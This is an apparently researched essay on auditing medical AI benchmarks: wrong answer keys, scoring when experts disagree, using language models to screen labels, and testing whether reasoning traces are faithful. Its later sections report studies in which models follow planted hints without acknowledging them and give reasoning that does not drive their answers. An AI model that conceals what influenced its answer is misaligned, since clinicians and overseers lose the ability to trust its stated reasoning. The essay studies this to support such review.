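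Small changes in wording can matter as much as a figure. In another question, a 78-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease has bacteria in her urine and keeps losing things around the house. The MedQA version can be read as describing a recent decline, which might mean a urinary infection that needs an antibiotic. In the corrected version, her forgetfulness is part of her ongoing dementia, so she has bacteria without symptoms of infection and the right choice is no treatment.

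Models rarely flag defective questions. Neither o1 nor the smaller o3-mini flagged a problem with any of the 26 questions, and GPT-5.2 Pro, a later OpenAI model, flagged only six. Reviewers should not assume that a question is complete because a model answered it without flagging a problem. Other automated screening can help physicians decide which answer keys to check first.

A match with the source confirms that a question is complete and up to date with its exam bank, but the bank's answer may be outdated, so step 6 separately checks answers against guidelines. Tracing also requires a maintained source, which some benchmarks lack. Liu and colleagues could not audit MedMCQA this way because its compilers took Indian entrance exam questions from many websites and books. PubMedQA was also unsuitable because its questions come from the abstracts of research papers.

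### Auditing only the wrong answers

Before the audit, o1's accuracy was 1,210 / 1,273, or 95.1%. Without the 26 faulty questions, it is 1,210 / 1,247, or 97.0%. This corrected figure is biased upward because Liu and colleagues looked for faults only in questions that o1 had missed. Every exclusion therefore removed a mistake, while any faulty questions among the 1,210 still counted as correct.

If k of those 1,210 questions are also faulty, dropping them too gives an accuracy of (1,210 − k) / (1,247 − k), which falls as k rises. In the Med-Gemini relabelling, Saab and colleagues' physicians found faults in 7.4% of the test set, or about 94 questions. If these include the 26, then k, the number of faulty questions that o1 answered in line with the key, is about 68. Dropping those as well would give 1,142 / 1,179, or 96.9%. The two studies defined faults differently, so this estimate is rough,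 but it suggests that the bias from dropping questions is small here.

The bias can be much larger when the organisers correct wrong keys instead of dropping the questions. An answer that matched a wrong key was marked right and is now marked wrong. A model could match wrong keys quite often if it had memorised the published answers during training. The last row of this table uses an invented number of such matches.

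| Treatment of the faulty questions | Correct | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,210 | 1,273 | 95.1% |
| Drop the 26 found among the wrong answers | 1,210 | 1,247 | 97.0% |
| Also drop an estimated 68 among the correct answers | 1,142 | 1,179 | 96.9% |
| Drop the 26 and correct 20 wrong keys that o1 matched | 1,190 | 1,247 | 95.4% |

With only 20 such matches, most of the improvement disappears.

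A one-sided audit also distorts comparisons between models. The 1,247 remaining questions exclude the faulty ones that o1 missed but include those that only a rival missed, which gives o1 an unfair advantage. To avoid both problems, the organisers can check the keys of a random sample of the questions answered correctly and weight the results, as they would when sampling traces.

### Checking a sample of the keys

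Checking every answer key is often too expensive, but a small review can still show what kinds of fault to expect. A practising physician read questions from four of the 30 medical benchmarks in *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026). The physician assessed whether each question was clear and had enough clinical detail, and whether its answer options were correct and appropriate.

Some MedQA questions had the familiar fault of referring to a photograph of a patient's nails, a heart tracing or a study summary that was not included. MedMCQA had more basic defects. One question asks when "blockers" are indicated, presumably meaning beta-blockers. Another asks for the right angle of a dental blade, but its options A, B, C and D have no text. A third asks for the concentration of an eye drop without giving units. One PubMedQA item was not a question.

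In one question from CareQA, a benchmark based on Spanish healthcare exams, a diabetic patient has a fever and a large, painful swelling near the anus with dying skin over it. Surgical drainage is the best option listed, but the physician noted that the patient should also receive antibiotics, and no option combines the two. A model that recommended both would give better advice than any of the options. Clinicians reviewing its trace need to know this, or they may count the antibiotics as an error because they aren't in the key.

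Warner and colleagues present these questions as examples and give no error rate. In *ObGynLongBench*, Xiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample to check their benchmark of 1,500 multiple-choice questions. They built the benchmark from the records of 976 pregnancies at a hospital in China. An independent check was especially important because language models had done much of the work of extracting rules from textbooks and guidelines, matching them to patients and writing the questions.

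Three resident physicians in obstetrics and gynaecology, none of whom had helped to build the benchmark, reviewed the same 100 randomly chosen questions. They had the patient's full record up to the decision and classified each answer key as correct, incorrect or uncertain. By majority vote, 96 keys were correct and one was incorrect. Three were uncertain, including one on which each physician gave a different verdict. The physicians agreed unanimously on 90 keys.

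From this result Xiang and colleagues estimate that fewer than 5% of all the keys are clearly incorrect. A binomial confidence interval tests whether one wrong key in 100 justifies that claim. The upper limit of the exact 95% interval is the error rate p at which a sample of 100 would contain at most one wrong key only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)^100 + 100p(1 − p)^99 = 0.025

The solution is p = 5.4%, and the lower limit, calculated in a similar way, is 0.03%, so the usual interval extends slightly beyond 5%. Correcting for the sample being a fifteenth of the benchmark lowers the upper limit only to about 5.3%. A one-sided 95% limit, which puts the whole 5% chance of error on the upper side, is 4.7%. The claim therefore passes the one-sided test but narrowly fails the stricter two-sided one. Two wrong keys in a sample of 200 would have passed both, with an upper limit of 3.6% on the two-sided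 test.

The three uncertain keys matter more than this difference. The physicians could not endorse 4 of the 100 keys, including these three (95% interval about 1% to 10%).

Intervals don't account for mistakes by the physicians, and this design made one kind of mistake more likely because the residents saw the key from the start. The physicians in the Med-Gemini study agreed much more often once they had seen the key, so some of the residents may also have accepted answers they would not have chosen themselves. The true rate of wrong keys could then be higher than the sample suggests. Having the residents answer first would have revealed how often they accepted such answers.

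### When experts divide

Some disagreements survive every step of the procedure. The question is complete, the source has not changed, the guidelines allow more than one course of action, and the clinicians still choose different answers. Suppose three of five physicians choose A and two choose B. The organisers could score the model in three ways:

- With a single key, the majority's choice is correct and everything else is wrong.
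- With a set of acceptable answers, any answer with enough support is correct.
- With a distribution of expert answers, each answer earns the share of physicians who chose it.

| Model's answer | Single key | Acceptable set | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single key is the simplest method and makes it easy to compare models with earlier results. But it gives B, which two of the five physicians chose, the same score as C, which none chose. The key can also depend heavily on who sat on the panel. If 60% of all suitable physicians prefer A and the rest prefer B, a new panel of five would have a majority for B about 32% of the time.

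An acceptable set solves this problem, but someone has to decide how much support an answer needs. If one vote in five is enough, a single physician's mistake can make a wrong answer acceptable. The distribution needs no threshold and keeps the most information. However, it makes a perfect score impossible on any question that divides the physicians, and the shares are imprecise when they come from only five people. The shares also measure how popular an answer is, not how good it is.

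One argument for forcing a consensus is that a patient can usually receive only one of two competing treatments, so a doctor has to choose. Another is that disagreement can result from an error. If two physicians overlooked the kidney disease that makes drug B dangerous, they would probably withdraw their answer once a colleague pointed it out. A distribution based on their first answers would give the model 0.4 of a mark for a dangerous prescription. Discussion, or adjudication by a more senior clinician, can remove such errors before they affect the score. The Med-Gemini results are consistent with this view, since many first disagreements disappeared when the physicians saw the key.

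The case for preserving disagreement is that a forced consensus can hide real uncertainty. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that an adjudicator's verdict should count as one more expert opinion, because a different adjudicator might have decided differently. They add that a key based on one physician's answer doesn't show that experts agree, because no other experts were asked. They cite the dermatology study by Stutz and colleagues as evidence that ignoring this uncertainty makes models look better than they are.

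Elangovan and colleagues model an expert's answer to a question as the toss of a weighted coin. If a share p of experts favours the majority's answer, another expert of the same kind will match it with probability p. When experts split three to two on each question, a competent physician should therefore score about 60% against a single key. On 100 such questions, the physician's chance of scoring 80% or more is about 1 in 60,000. Someone who guesses between two answers would score 50%, so these questions barely separate experts from guessers. A model that always chose the majority's answer would score 100% and appear far better than any physician, although two in five physicians had rejected each of its answers.

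Real data fit this prediction well. Elangovan and colleagues took 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled for various findings, and compared three other radiologists' answers with the majority label. The three matched the majority label about 95% of the time when all five had agreed, but 63% of the time when the five had split three to two.

The effect can reverse a comparison with AI. One task was to spot devices such as tubes and pacemakers, scored by F1, which combines the share of devices found with the share of reported devices that were correct. On images with full agreement, the radiologists scored 0.98, more than 0.22 higher than Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. On images where the experts split three to two, the radiologists scored 0.72 and four models averaged 0.76, so a test using only those images would make the models look better. Elangovan and colleagues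 recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement, so that clear cases show who is competent.

These arguments are compatible if the organisers apply them in order. They should first let the physicians discuss the question and consult the guidelines, because this removes errors at little risk. If both answers still have informed support, the organisers should accept both, since a vote or a senior colleague's ruling adds no medical evidence. In a review of reasoning, accepting both is usually better than giving partial credit, because the clinicians can judge whether the trace gives good reasons for its answer. The organisers should keep the original votes so that others can apply a different rule.

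The choice of scoring rule can change a model's score by more than the gap between leading models. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, the physicians agree on 80 and split three to two on the other 20. A model answers 76 of the agreed questions correctly. On the split questions, it gives the majority's answer 12 times and the minority's 8 times. It scores 88% with a single key, 96% with acceptable sets and 86.4% with distributions, where the highest possible score is 92%. On the agreed questions alone, it scores 95% under all three rules.

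## Screening a large answer key before physicians see it

The physicians who relabelled MedQA for the Med-Gemini study spent about four and a quarter minutes on each question. At that pace, one physician would need about 700 hours to review a benchmark of 10,000 questions, and a panel of three would need over 2,000 hours in total. Organisers of a benchmark this large can have language models check every reference answer first, then give physicians the ones the models flag. This works only if nearly all the answers the models pass are correct, which is harder to establish than whether the flagged ones are wrong.

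### The audit of MedCalc-Bench

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can calculate a clinical score or laboratory value from a patient's notes. Its test set has 1,047 items and covers 55 calculators from MDCalc, a website that many US physicians use. The developers had GPT-4 extract the relevant values from each note, then ran them through their own code for each calculator. The result became the item's label, or reference answer. For most numerical items, an answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the label.

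Either stage can go wrong. One item describes a diabetic man whose blood has become dangerously acidic and asks for his albumin-corrected anion gap, a measure of unexplained acid. The formula is sodium − chloride − bicarbonate + 2.5 × (4 − albumin), but the note gives no albumin level. GPT-4 instead used his haemoglobin of 17.1 g/dL, which is physiologically impossible for albumin. This made the label 136 − 101 − 5 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1), or −2.75. The uncorrected gap is 30, which is very high and fits his condition. A model that declined to answer because the albumin was missing would have been marked wrong.

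Between July and October 2025, a team that included three physicians checked the test labels in three phases.

In the first phase, a language model with web search received the note, the question, the label and the working behind it, and judged whether the label was correct. The team ran the model five times on each item and flagged the label if at least four runs rejected it. This flagged 279 labels (26.6%) across 40 of the 55 calculators. A physician read the model's criticisms of seven flagged labels and agreed with all seven. This is weak support because the physician had seen the model's argument.

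Requiring at least four of five runs to reject a label before flagging it is meant to limit false alarms. Suppose each run rejects 20% of correct labels and 80% of faulty ones. If the runs' errors were independent, the rule would flag 0.7% of correct labels (5 × 0.2^4 × 0.8 + 0.2^5) and 74% of faulty ones, missing about a quarter of the faults. But runs of the same model are not independent. If the model has learned an outdated formula, all five runs may reject a correct label for the same reason.

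In the second phase, five fresh runs calculated each score from the note and question alone, without seeing the old label. They could search the web, run code, or answer "unknown" if the note lacked essential information. The team accepted a new label only when a large majority of the runs agreed, which happened for 887 items. It then compared the old and new labels:

relative error = |original − recomputed| / max(|original|, |recomputed|)

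The team flagged an original label as a likely mistake if its relative error against the new label was above 5%. For example, one item asks for the creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, of an underweight 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg and has a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL. The question specifies actual weight for underweight patients, so the original label is (140 − 87) × 48 / (72 × 1.4), or 25.2 mL/min. If the new runs had wrongly used his ideal weight, about 59.6 kg, they would have produced 31.3 mL/min. The relative error would have been 6.1 / 31.3, or 19%, and the team would have flagged a correct label. The formula only measures how far apart the two labels are, so someone still has to find out which one is wrong.

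The two labels differed by more than 5% on 220 items, and the runs marked the score on another 66 as impossible to compute from the note. These 286 likely errors make up 27.3% of the test set. The first phase flagged a similar number, 279, but the two phases may have flagged different items.

In the third phase, the team ranked items by disagreement, counting "unknown" as the largest possible disagreement, and sampled 50 from the ranked list. One physician with suitable expertise reviewed each item without seeing either label. The physician could consult guidelines and calculators, and could answer that the score was not computable. The recomputed labels matched the physician's answer on 37 of the 50 items (74%, 95% interval 60% to 84%), and the original labels matched on 10 (20%, 95% interval 11% to 33%).

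### What the 50 disputed items can show

These percentages describe items that the team chose because the labels disagreed. When two labels differ widely, at least one must be wrong, so the original labels were bound to do worse on these items than on the benchmark as a whole. A rough projection requires assuming that the 50 items represent all 286 flagged ones and that both labels are right wherever they agree.

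| Items | Number | Original label right | Recomputed label right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as likely errors | 286 | 57 | 212 |
| Both labels agree | 601 | 601 (assumed) | 601 (assumed) |
| No recomputed label | 160 | unknown | none |

Without the last row, the original labels would be right on 74% of items and the recomputed labels on 92%. The gap is about 17 points, compared with 54 among the disputed items.

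Both assumptions are doubtful. The sample may contain the worst of the flagged labels, in which case the original labels are better than the table suggests. Physicians also checked none of the 601 items on which the labels agree, and GPT-4 and the newer model may have made the same mistake there. The team made a similar projection but counted the 160 unresolved items as agreements, which is wrong because those items have no accepted recomputed label. They are probably among the hardest in the benchmark, so physicians should review them too.

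Some of the 286 likely errors may be differences that the team's own physicians would have accepted. For whole-number scores below 20, the team counted a label as matching if it was within one point of the physician's answer. But an original score of 3 and a recomputed score of 4 have a relative error of 25%, so the team would flag the item even though a physician who answered 3 would match both labels.

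Because only one physician reviewed each item, the review couldn't measure how often physicians agree with each other. On the 13 items where the physician disagreed with the recomputed label, the physician may have made a mistake, or the question may have had two defensible answers. The physicians' comments suggest that the second explanation was common. Many notes follow a patient over weeks or months, and the question often doesn't specify whether to calculate the score at admission, at the worst point or at discharge.

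Formulas also change. To compare opioids, doctors convert a daily dose into the equivalent amount of morphine. Under older US guidance, doctors multiplied methadone doses above 60 mg a day by 12, but under current guidance they multiply them by 4.7. A patient on 80 mg a day takes the equivalent of 960 mg of morphine under the older rule and 376 mg under the current one. Some states still publish the older rule. A second physician working independently would have revealed how often such choices changed the answer.

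### Manual review and code review

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) found fewer faults when they manually reviewed the same test set for *From Scores to Steps*. A board-certified clinician re-examined every item the first readers questioned, so the clinician could not correct faults they had missed. The team removed 108 items and kept 940. If the physicians' results hold for all 286 flagged items, about 229 of the original labels are wrong, so the manual review probably missed many faults.

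A third approach is to check the code that produced the labels. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, compared all 55 calculators with their clinical sources and found over 20 errors. In the Charlson index, which adds up points for a patient's chronic diseases, the programmer had misspelled "disease" in a variable name, so no patient received points for liver disease. Correcting that word fixes all the affected labels, and anyone can confirm the error by reading the code.

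Organisers should check any code before they screen individual items. But code review can't find a haemoglobin value entered as albumin, so they also need to compare the extracted values with the notes.

### What wrong labels do to scores and training

The team found that the original labels understated the accuracy of frontier models by 16 to 23 percentage points. Suppose, for example, that a model gets 85% of the scores right and a quarter of the labels are wrong. If the model's errors are unrelated to the labels' errors and it never matches a wrong label, it will score 0.85 × 0.75, or about 64%, a loss of 21 points. Stronger models lose more because more of their correct answers are marked wrong.

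*ClinicalBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about hospital records, had a similar problem with its answer key. An emergency physician reviewed 241 records and rated only 44% of the reference answers fully correct. When the automatic scoring rejected an answer that the physician accepted, the cause was a faulty reference answer 63% of the time. However, the physician had designed the system being tested and so had an interest in finding fault with the key, and no second reviewer checked the ratings.

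Correcting a benchmark also means that scores on its different versions are not comparable. In the MedCalc-Bench team's tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.6% on the original release and 80.5% on a revision that the developers posted in November 2025. The revision replaced about 70% of the test items and annotations, so better labels explain only part of the increase. Researchers should therefore state which version they used when they report a score.

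Wrong labels also affect models trained on them. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, so if the reward depends on matching the label, training on a wrong label reinforces a mistake. The team trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 items from the benchmark's training set. One copy was rewarded for matching the original labels and the other for matching recomputed ones. On the 50 items that physicians had answered, the copy trained with recomputed labels was 13.5 points more accurate (95% interval 10.6 to 16.6).

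Because everything else was the same, this is good evidence that the labels caused the difference, but the size of the difference is less certain. The two kinds of label tend to differ most on these 50 items, so the items probably exaggerate the benefit. The interval also looks too narrow to reflect the uncertainty from using only 50 items. On the 887 items with recomputed labels, the gap was 8.7 points, but that test used the same kind of label as the better copy's training. Across MedQA and two revised versions of MedCalc-Bench, the advantage was only about 0.9 points.

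### A second model to defend the key

Examination questions have no formula to recompute, so a model has to judge the answer key from its medical knowledge. *From Small to Large* includes an audit of this kind. The study tested twelve models on 3,076 questions from four benchmarks, including MedQA, then selected 612 of those questions to audit: the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, the 107 that all twelve models missed, and 60 drawn at random from the 1,448 that all twelve answered correctly.

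Claude Opus 5.5, which was not one of the twelve models, saw each question with its options and key. It did not see the other models' answers or the question's group. It first chose its own answer, then rated the key. A second model reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined every flag, and a flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key. Of 136 flags, 125 stood.

| Questions | Audited | First flags | Flags upheld | Key wrong or outdated | Ambiguous, flawed or with another good answer |
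|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models disagreed | 445 | 68 | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 68 | 65 | 19 | 46 |
| All twelve models solved | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 25 of the upheld flags mean that the key is wrong or outdated. The other 100 concern questions that are ambiguous or flawed, or that have a second good answer. For these, dropping the question or accepting another answer may be better than changing the key.

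Removing all 125 flagged questions raised every model's score by two to three points. The ranking stayed the same except that DeepSeek V4 Flash moved ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, with which it had been tied. The higher scores do not show that the flags were right, because all the models had missed the same 65 of the removed questions. Removing any 65 questions that every model missed would have raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 1.9 points, more than half of its total gain of about 3 points, even if the questions were sound.

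The auditor flagged none of the 60 solved questions that served as controls, which suggests that it does not object to keys indiscriminately. The controls are weaker evidence about faults in the rest of the benchmark. By the rule of three, up to 5% of the solved questions, or about 70 of the 1,448, could still draw a flag. The audit did not sample the 1,076 questions that fell into none of the three groups.

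No clinician has reviewed the flags, so none of these 125 questions has been proved faulty. The defender's agreement adds some support, but two language models can share a false belief. On 94 of the questions that all twelve models missed, at least eight chose the same option. The audit upheld flags on 59 of these, and on 45 the defender's own answer matched theirs. Either the models are right and the key is wrong, or they learned the same mistake from similar training data. A physician with the relevant guideline could settle many of these cases.

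### When models correct the key that marks them

If the model that corrects a key shares a mistake with the models being tested, the corrected key will mark that mistake as right. Scores then rise, which can look like evidence that the old key was wrong. Krohn-Grimberghe examined 58 items that GPT-5.2 had failed, using the model's assessment of its own answers as a guide, and attributed 19 of the failures to the benchmark. Ten of these came from a bug in the code for one calculator, which anyone can verify without relying on the model, so a clinician's opinion is needed more for the other nine.

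Hiding the old label, as the MedCalc-Bench team did in its second phase, prevents a model from accepting a number just because it looks plausible. The auditor in *From Small to Large* could see the key while choosing its answer, so it may have accepted some faulty keys. But hiding the label doesn't correct anything false the model has already learned. Using a model from a different developer helps a little, though developers train their models on much of the same text.

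Allowing the model to abstain reduces another kind of error. If it has to give a number for the diabetic man's corrected anion gap, it must make up an albumin level, and five runs might all use the same normal value. If it can abstain, the runs can report that the level is missing. The model may also abstain when a clinician could reasonably infer the missing value, so physicians should check these items as well. If they agree that the score can't be computed, the organisers can keep the item and make "cannot be computed" the correct answer, as the team did.

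Neither measure can detect faults that every run missed. To estimate how many there are, physicians have to check a random sample of the items that passed, mixed with flagged ones so that they can't tell which are which. Suppose they check 100 of the 601 MedCalc-Bench items on which the two labels agree and find four wrong labels. The screen would have missed about 24 faults in all (95% interval about 7 to 60) and caught an estimated 229. If they found 20 wrong labels, it would have missed about 120, roughly a third of all the faults among the 887 items, and physicians would need to check many more of the unflagged items.

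## Obtaining the reasoning text and testing whether the answer depends on it

Once the answer key is sound, the organisers can collect the reasoning. They may get any of four kinds of text, depending on the model and the prompt.

| Text | What a clinician can judge | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace of an open-weight model | Every step the model wrote before answering | Whether the answer depends on those steps, though the organisers can test this |
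| Provider's summary of a hidden trace | The medical content of the summary | Whether an error or gap came from the model or from the summary |
| Reasoning written because the prompt asked for it | Every step written under that prompt | How the model answers without the request |
| Explanation written after the answer | Whether the explanation is sound and safe to rely on | How the model reached the answer |

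Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the organisers can save everything it writes. Companies that sell access to closed models usually withhold the full reasoning text. Anthropic tells developers that the thinking text they receive is a summary of Claude's reasoning, and on some models even the summary is off by default. According to an older Anthropic page, *extended thinking*, a different model writes the summary. If a summary goes straight from the symptoms to a drug, a clinician can't tell whether Claude never considered allergies or the summarising model left that part out. Reviewers should therefore not count omissions from a summary as errors.

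Asking for reasoning can change the answers. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on real clinical text, with and without a request to work step by step. The request lowered the average scores of 82 of the 95 models, including GPT-4o by 3.5 points. A review of requested reasoning therefore applies to the model when prompted that way, and doctors may use it differently. If the model also has a hidden trace, it may have reached its answer there before writing the visible steps.

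A model writes its output in order, so an explanation that follows the answer cannot have influenced it.

For every response, the organisers should record the exact model version, the date, the full prompt and the settings, including the temperature (which controls randomness), the length limit and any summary option. These details matter because providers change their systems without much notice. A developer reports in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that one summary setting had begun to return nothing.

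### Traces that stop before the answer

Some traces are incomplete because the model reached its length limit. Adewuyi and colleagues gave their maternal and child health model, MamaReason, up to 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to reason about each of 434 cases. In 94 cases it produced no usable answer, nearly always because it was still reasoning at the limit. The software then prompted it to finish and allowed another 512 tokens.

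In 75 of the 94 unfinished traces, text-matching rules found a diagnosis the model had already chosen, in phrases such as "let's go with". The final answer repeated that diagnosis in 67 of the 75. For an earlier version of the model, trained without reinforcement learning, the figure was 58 of 75.

The remaining cases can mislead reviewers. In one, the model chose juvenile idiopathic arthritis in its trace but answered osteosarcoma, which the automatic grader accepted. A clinician who read that trace as the reasoning behind the answer would be judging an argument for a different disease. In another, the model gave "postpartum hemorrhage due to coagulopathy" in its trace but answered only "postpartum hemorrhage", which the grader rejected because it omitted the clotting disorder.

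The cases form 217 pairs. The two cases in each pair have details that point to different diagnoses, and a pair counts only if both answers are right. MamaReason got 45.2% of pairs right before the request to finish and 63.6% after it. Reading off the diagnoses already in the unfinished traces gave 59.4%. So most of the apparent reasoning failures that the extra request fixed were failures to give a final answer. This is one model on one benchmark, but it takes little effort to save the unfinished trace, the continuation and the reason the model stopped as a precaution, and to show reviewers where the continuation begins.

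The repeated diagnoses do not prove that the answers came from the traces, because a model that had effectively chosen its answer before writing anything would also name the same disease twice.

### Faithfulness and the perturbation test

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) divides faithfulness into three properties. A trace is sufficient if the answer can be predicted from it, necessary if the answer depends on it, and complete if it leaves out nothing in the prompt that affected the answer. A trace can have any one of these properties without the others, and none of them guarantees that the trace is medically correct.

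Researchers usually test for dependence by changing something and seeing whether the answer moves:

1. Run the unchanged question several times and record how often the answer varies by itself.
2. Make one edit. To test a step, delete or reverse it in the trace, remove everything after it and let the model continue. To test a clinical fact, change it in the question and let the model start again.
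3. Make a harmless edit to the same passage, such as a rewording.
4. Compare how often the answer changes in each condition.

Editing a fact shows whether the answer depends on the patient's findings. Only editing the trace shows whether it depends on the written reasoning.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* includes an example that shows why the harmless edit is needed. A newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving her heart. GPT-4o-mini inferred DiGeorge syndrome, chose low parathyroid hormone as the likely finding, and named five factors behind its choice. The researchers removed the factors from the question one at a time. Removing the heart defect changed the answer, but removing the small jaw and cleft palate did not. Three of the five removals changed the answer, giving a score of 0.60. The average score across six models and 150 MedQA questions was 0.233.

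But two of those three factors were DiGeorge syndrome and low parathyroid function, which are the model's conclusions rather than findings in the case, so it is unclear what removing them took out of the case. The model also changed its answer after one of three rewordings meant to keep every clinical detail, so some of the apparent influence may be noise. The same problem affects the finding that cited factors mattered less for correct answers (0.212) than for incorrect ones (0.398). Removals changed the answer more often on questions where the model's answers already varied from run to run, and a model is likely to be both less stable and less accurate on hard questions.

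Other problems make a step look less important than it is. Clinical evidence is often redundant. Without the white cells in his urine, the young man back from Cancun would still have painful urination after unprotected sex, and a doctor would still suspect *Chlamydia*. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested this idea with invented film reviews and similar tasks. Deleting a reasoning step changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time when the text contained a single cue and 35% of the time when the cues conflicted. A trace can also matter as a whole even if no single step does. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 55 points higher on arithmetic problems when it wrote out its reasoning, but deleting one step changed its answer only about 4% of the time.

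Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found that reasoning models often wrote a deleted idea again a few sentences later. Replacement sentences that the model had generated itself affected its decisions much more than handwritten ones with a similar meaning, which had little effect. Macar and colleagues therefore recommend regenerating the trace many times from the point of the edit and checking that the deleted idea has not returned.

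### The audit of medical traces

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, an audit published in August 2026, Xu, Gao and colleagues edited both traces and questions. They tested 14 models on four medical benchmarks, including MedQA. Nine were open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two were open-weight models trained to reason at length, and the other three were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They used 17 edits to the trace and 13 to the question, and collected about 364,000 responses.

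The main result comes from edits that changed the patient's age or sex, negated a finding or reversed a word for severity. For each of 10,615 edited questions, Xu and colleagues checked whether the new trace mentioned the edit and whether the answer changed. In one question, they replaced "acute mountain sickness" with "chronic mountain sickness", but Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute illness and recommended the same drug.

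| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Change mentioned in the trace | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Change not mentioned | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues call the 72.9% the chain-decoupling rate. Two further tests also suggested that the answers depend little on the reasoning. Deleting, reordering or altering steps in the trace changed accuracy by no more than 1.6 points in 11 of the 14 models. The nine standard open-weight models did about as well when told to answer without reasoning, with a median difference of 0.4 points in favour of answering directly.

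Two board-certified clinicians examined 197 of the edited questions, and in 98.5% of them neither found that the edit clearly called for a different answer. An unchanged answer was therefore usually acceptable, and a good trace may leave out a detail that makes no difference, so the result does not establish that 72.9% of medical traces are unfaithful. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not detect when a model processes the new detail and discards it without mentioning it. The trace edits also have a weakness, because the model still had the question and could work out the answer again. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

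Still, the general conclusion would be wrong only if all three tests misled in the same direction. The audit is good evidence that small open-weight models rarely depend on their written medical reasoning, but it is weaker evidence about large models. For the three closed models, Xu and colleagues saved only the answers, so the 72.9% excludes those models, and stronger ones have since replaced all three.

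The two clinicians also rated 75 changed answers for harm. One judged 17.3% of them harmful, and the other 33.3%. In one of these answers, a change to the patient's demographic details led a model to treat a case resembling sepsis as non-urgent.

### Evidence from larger and reasoning models

Tests of larger models on MedQA have had mixed results. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) removed one step at a time from the reasoning of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions, and about 10% of removals changed the answer. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests, the share of removals that changed the answer was under 2% for Claude Opus 4.6, 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 48% for Grok-4 in its reasoning mode. How much the answer depends on the reasoning varies so much between models that organisers have to test the one they are reviewing.

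Another method tests whether a trace is complete. The experimenter adds a hint to the prompt, such as "the correct answer is option B", and checks whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. When the hint was wrong, the three models Afolabi and colleagues tested chose the hinted option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude did so about half the time.

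Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 general and scientific questions. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. An earlier study cited by Young found a rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the full traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Clinical reviewers therefore have a strong reason to obtain the full trace, since the explanation shown to a user may leave out an influence that appears in the trace.

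The rest of a trace can still be true when it leaves out a hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such a trace may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. When they drew 16 traces per question from one small model, the chance that at least one mentioned a professor's suggestion rose to nearly 90%. Hints hidden in formatting stayed unmentioned however many traces they drew, so incompleteness explains only some of the omissions.

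Macar and colleagues took 40 traces in which a model had followed a wrong hint without mentioning it, and pasted the opening sentences of each into a prompt that contained no hint. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The hint's influence had built up gradually through slightly slanted steps. This is encouraging for clinical review, because a clinician who can't see the hint may still find those steps.

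### What a review of unfaithful reasoning is worth

Some researchers think that reviewing an unfaithful trace reveals little about the model. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* compares a model that produces such traces to a student who has memorised that sudden confusion in an elderly patient usually means delirium. The student does well until a diagnosis depends on a subtle heart tracing. If the student can also write a convincing explanation for any answer, marking the explanation will not show that the student relies on a memorised rule. On this view, an explanation is at best a hypothesis about how the model works.

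Others hold that the text deserves review because clinicians read it and act on it. *Critique of impure reason* argues that written reasoning is useful because it lets clinicians work out why they and the model disagree. If the text gives ten times the right dose, the patient is in the same danger whether or not the error influenced the model's answer. Xu and colleagues call a trace "decorative" if it doesn't drive the answer, but note that it may still help a reader check that answer.

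| Conclusion of a review | If the answer depends on the trace | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| This step is medically false | Holds | Holds |
| A doctor who acted on it could harm the patient | Holds | Holds |
| A given share of traces contain an unsound step | Holds for this prompt and these settings | Holds for this prompt and these settings |
| The false step caused the wrong answer | Possible, and testable by correcting the step | Fails |
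| Sound reasoning here means the model will do well with similar patients | Has some support | Has no support |

The case for reviewing the text is stronger, because the conclusions in the first three rows are enough to justify the work. But many published reviews also attribute a model's wrong answers to faults in its traces, and that claim needs a perturbation test to support it.

### A check before physicians start

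Reviewers cannot see faithfulness by reading. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends testing it in a separate experiment alongside the review, and a small version needs no physicians:

1. Confirm which kind of text the system returns, and set aside traces that stopped early.
2. Draw 100 questions at random from those in the review and run each five times unchanged.
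3. In each trace, reverse the step that most directly supports the answer, delete what follows and let the model continue. Do the same with a harmless rewording of that step.
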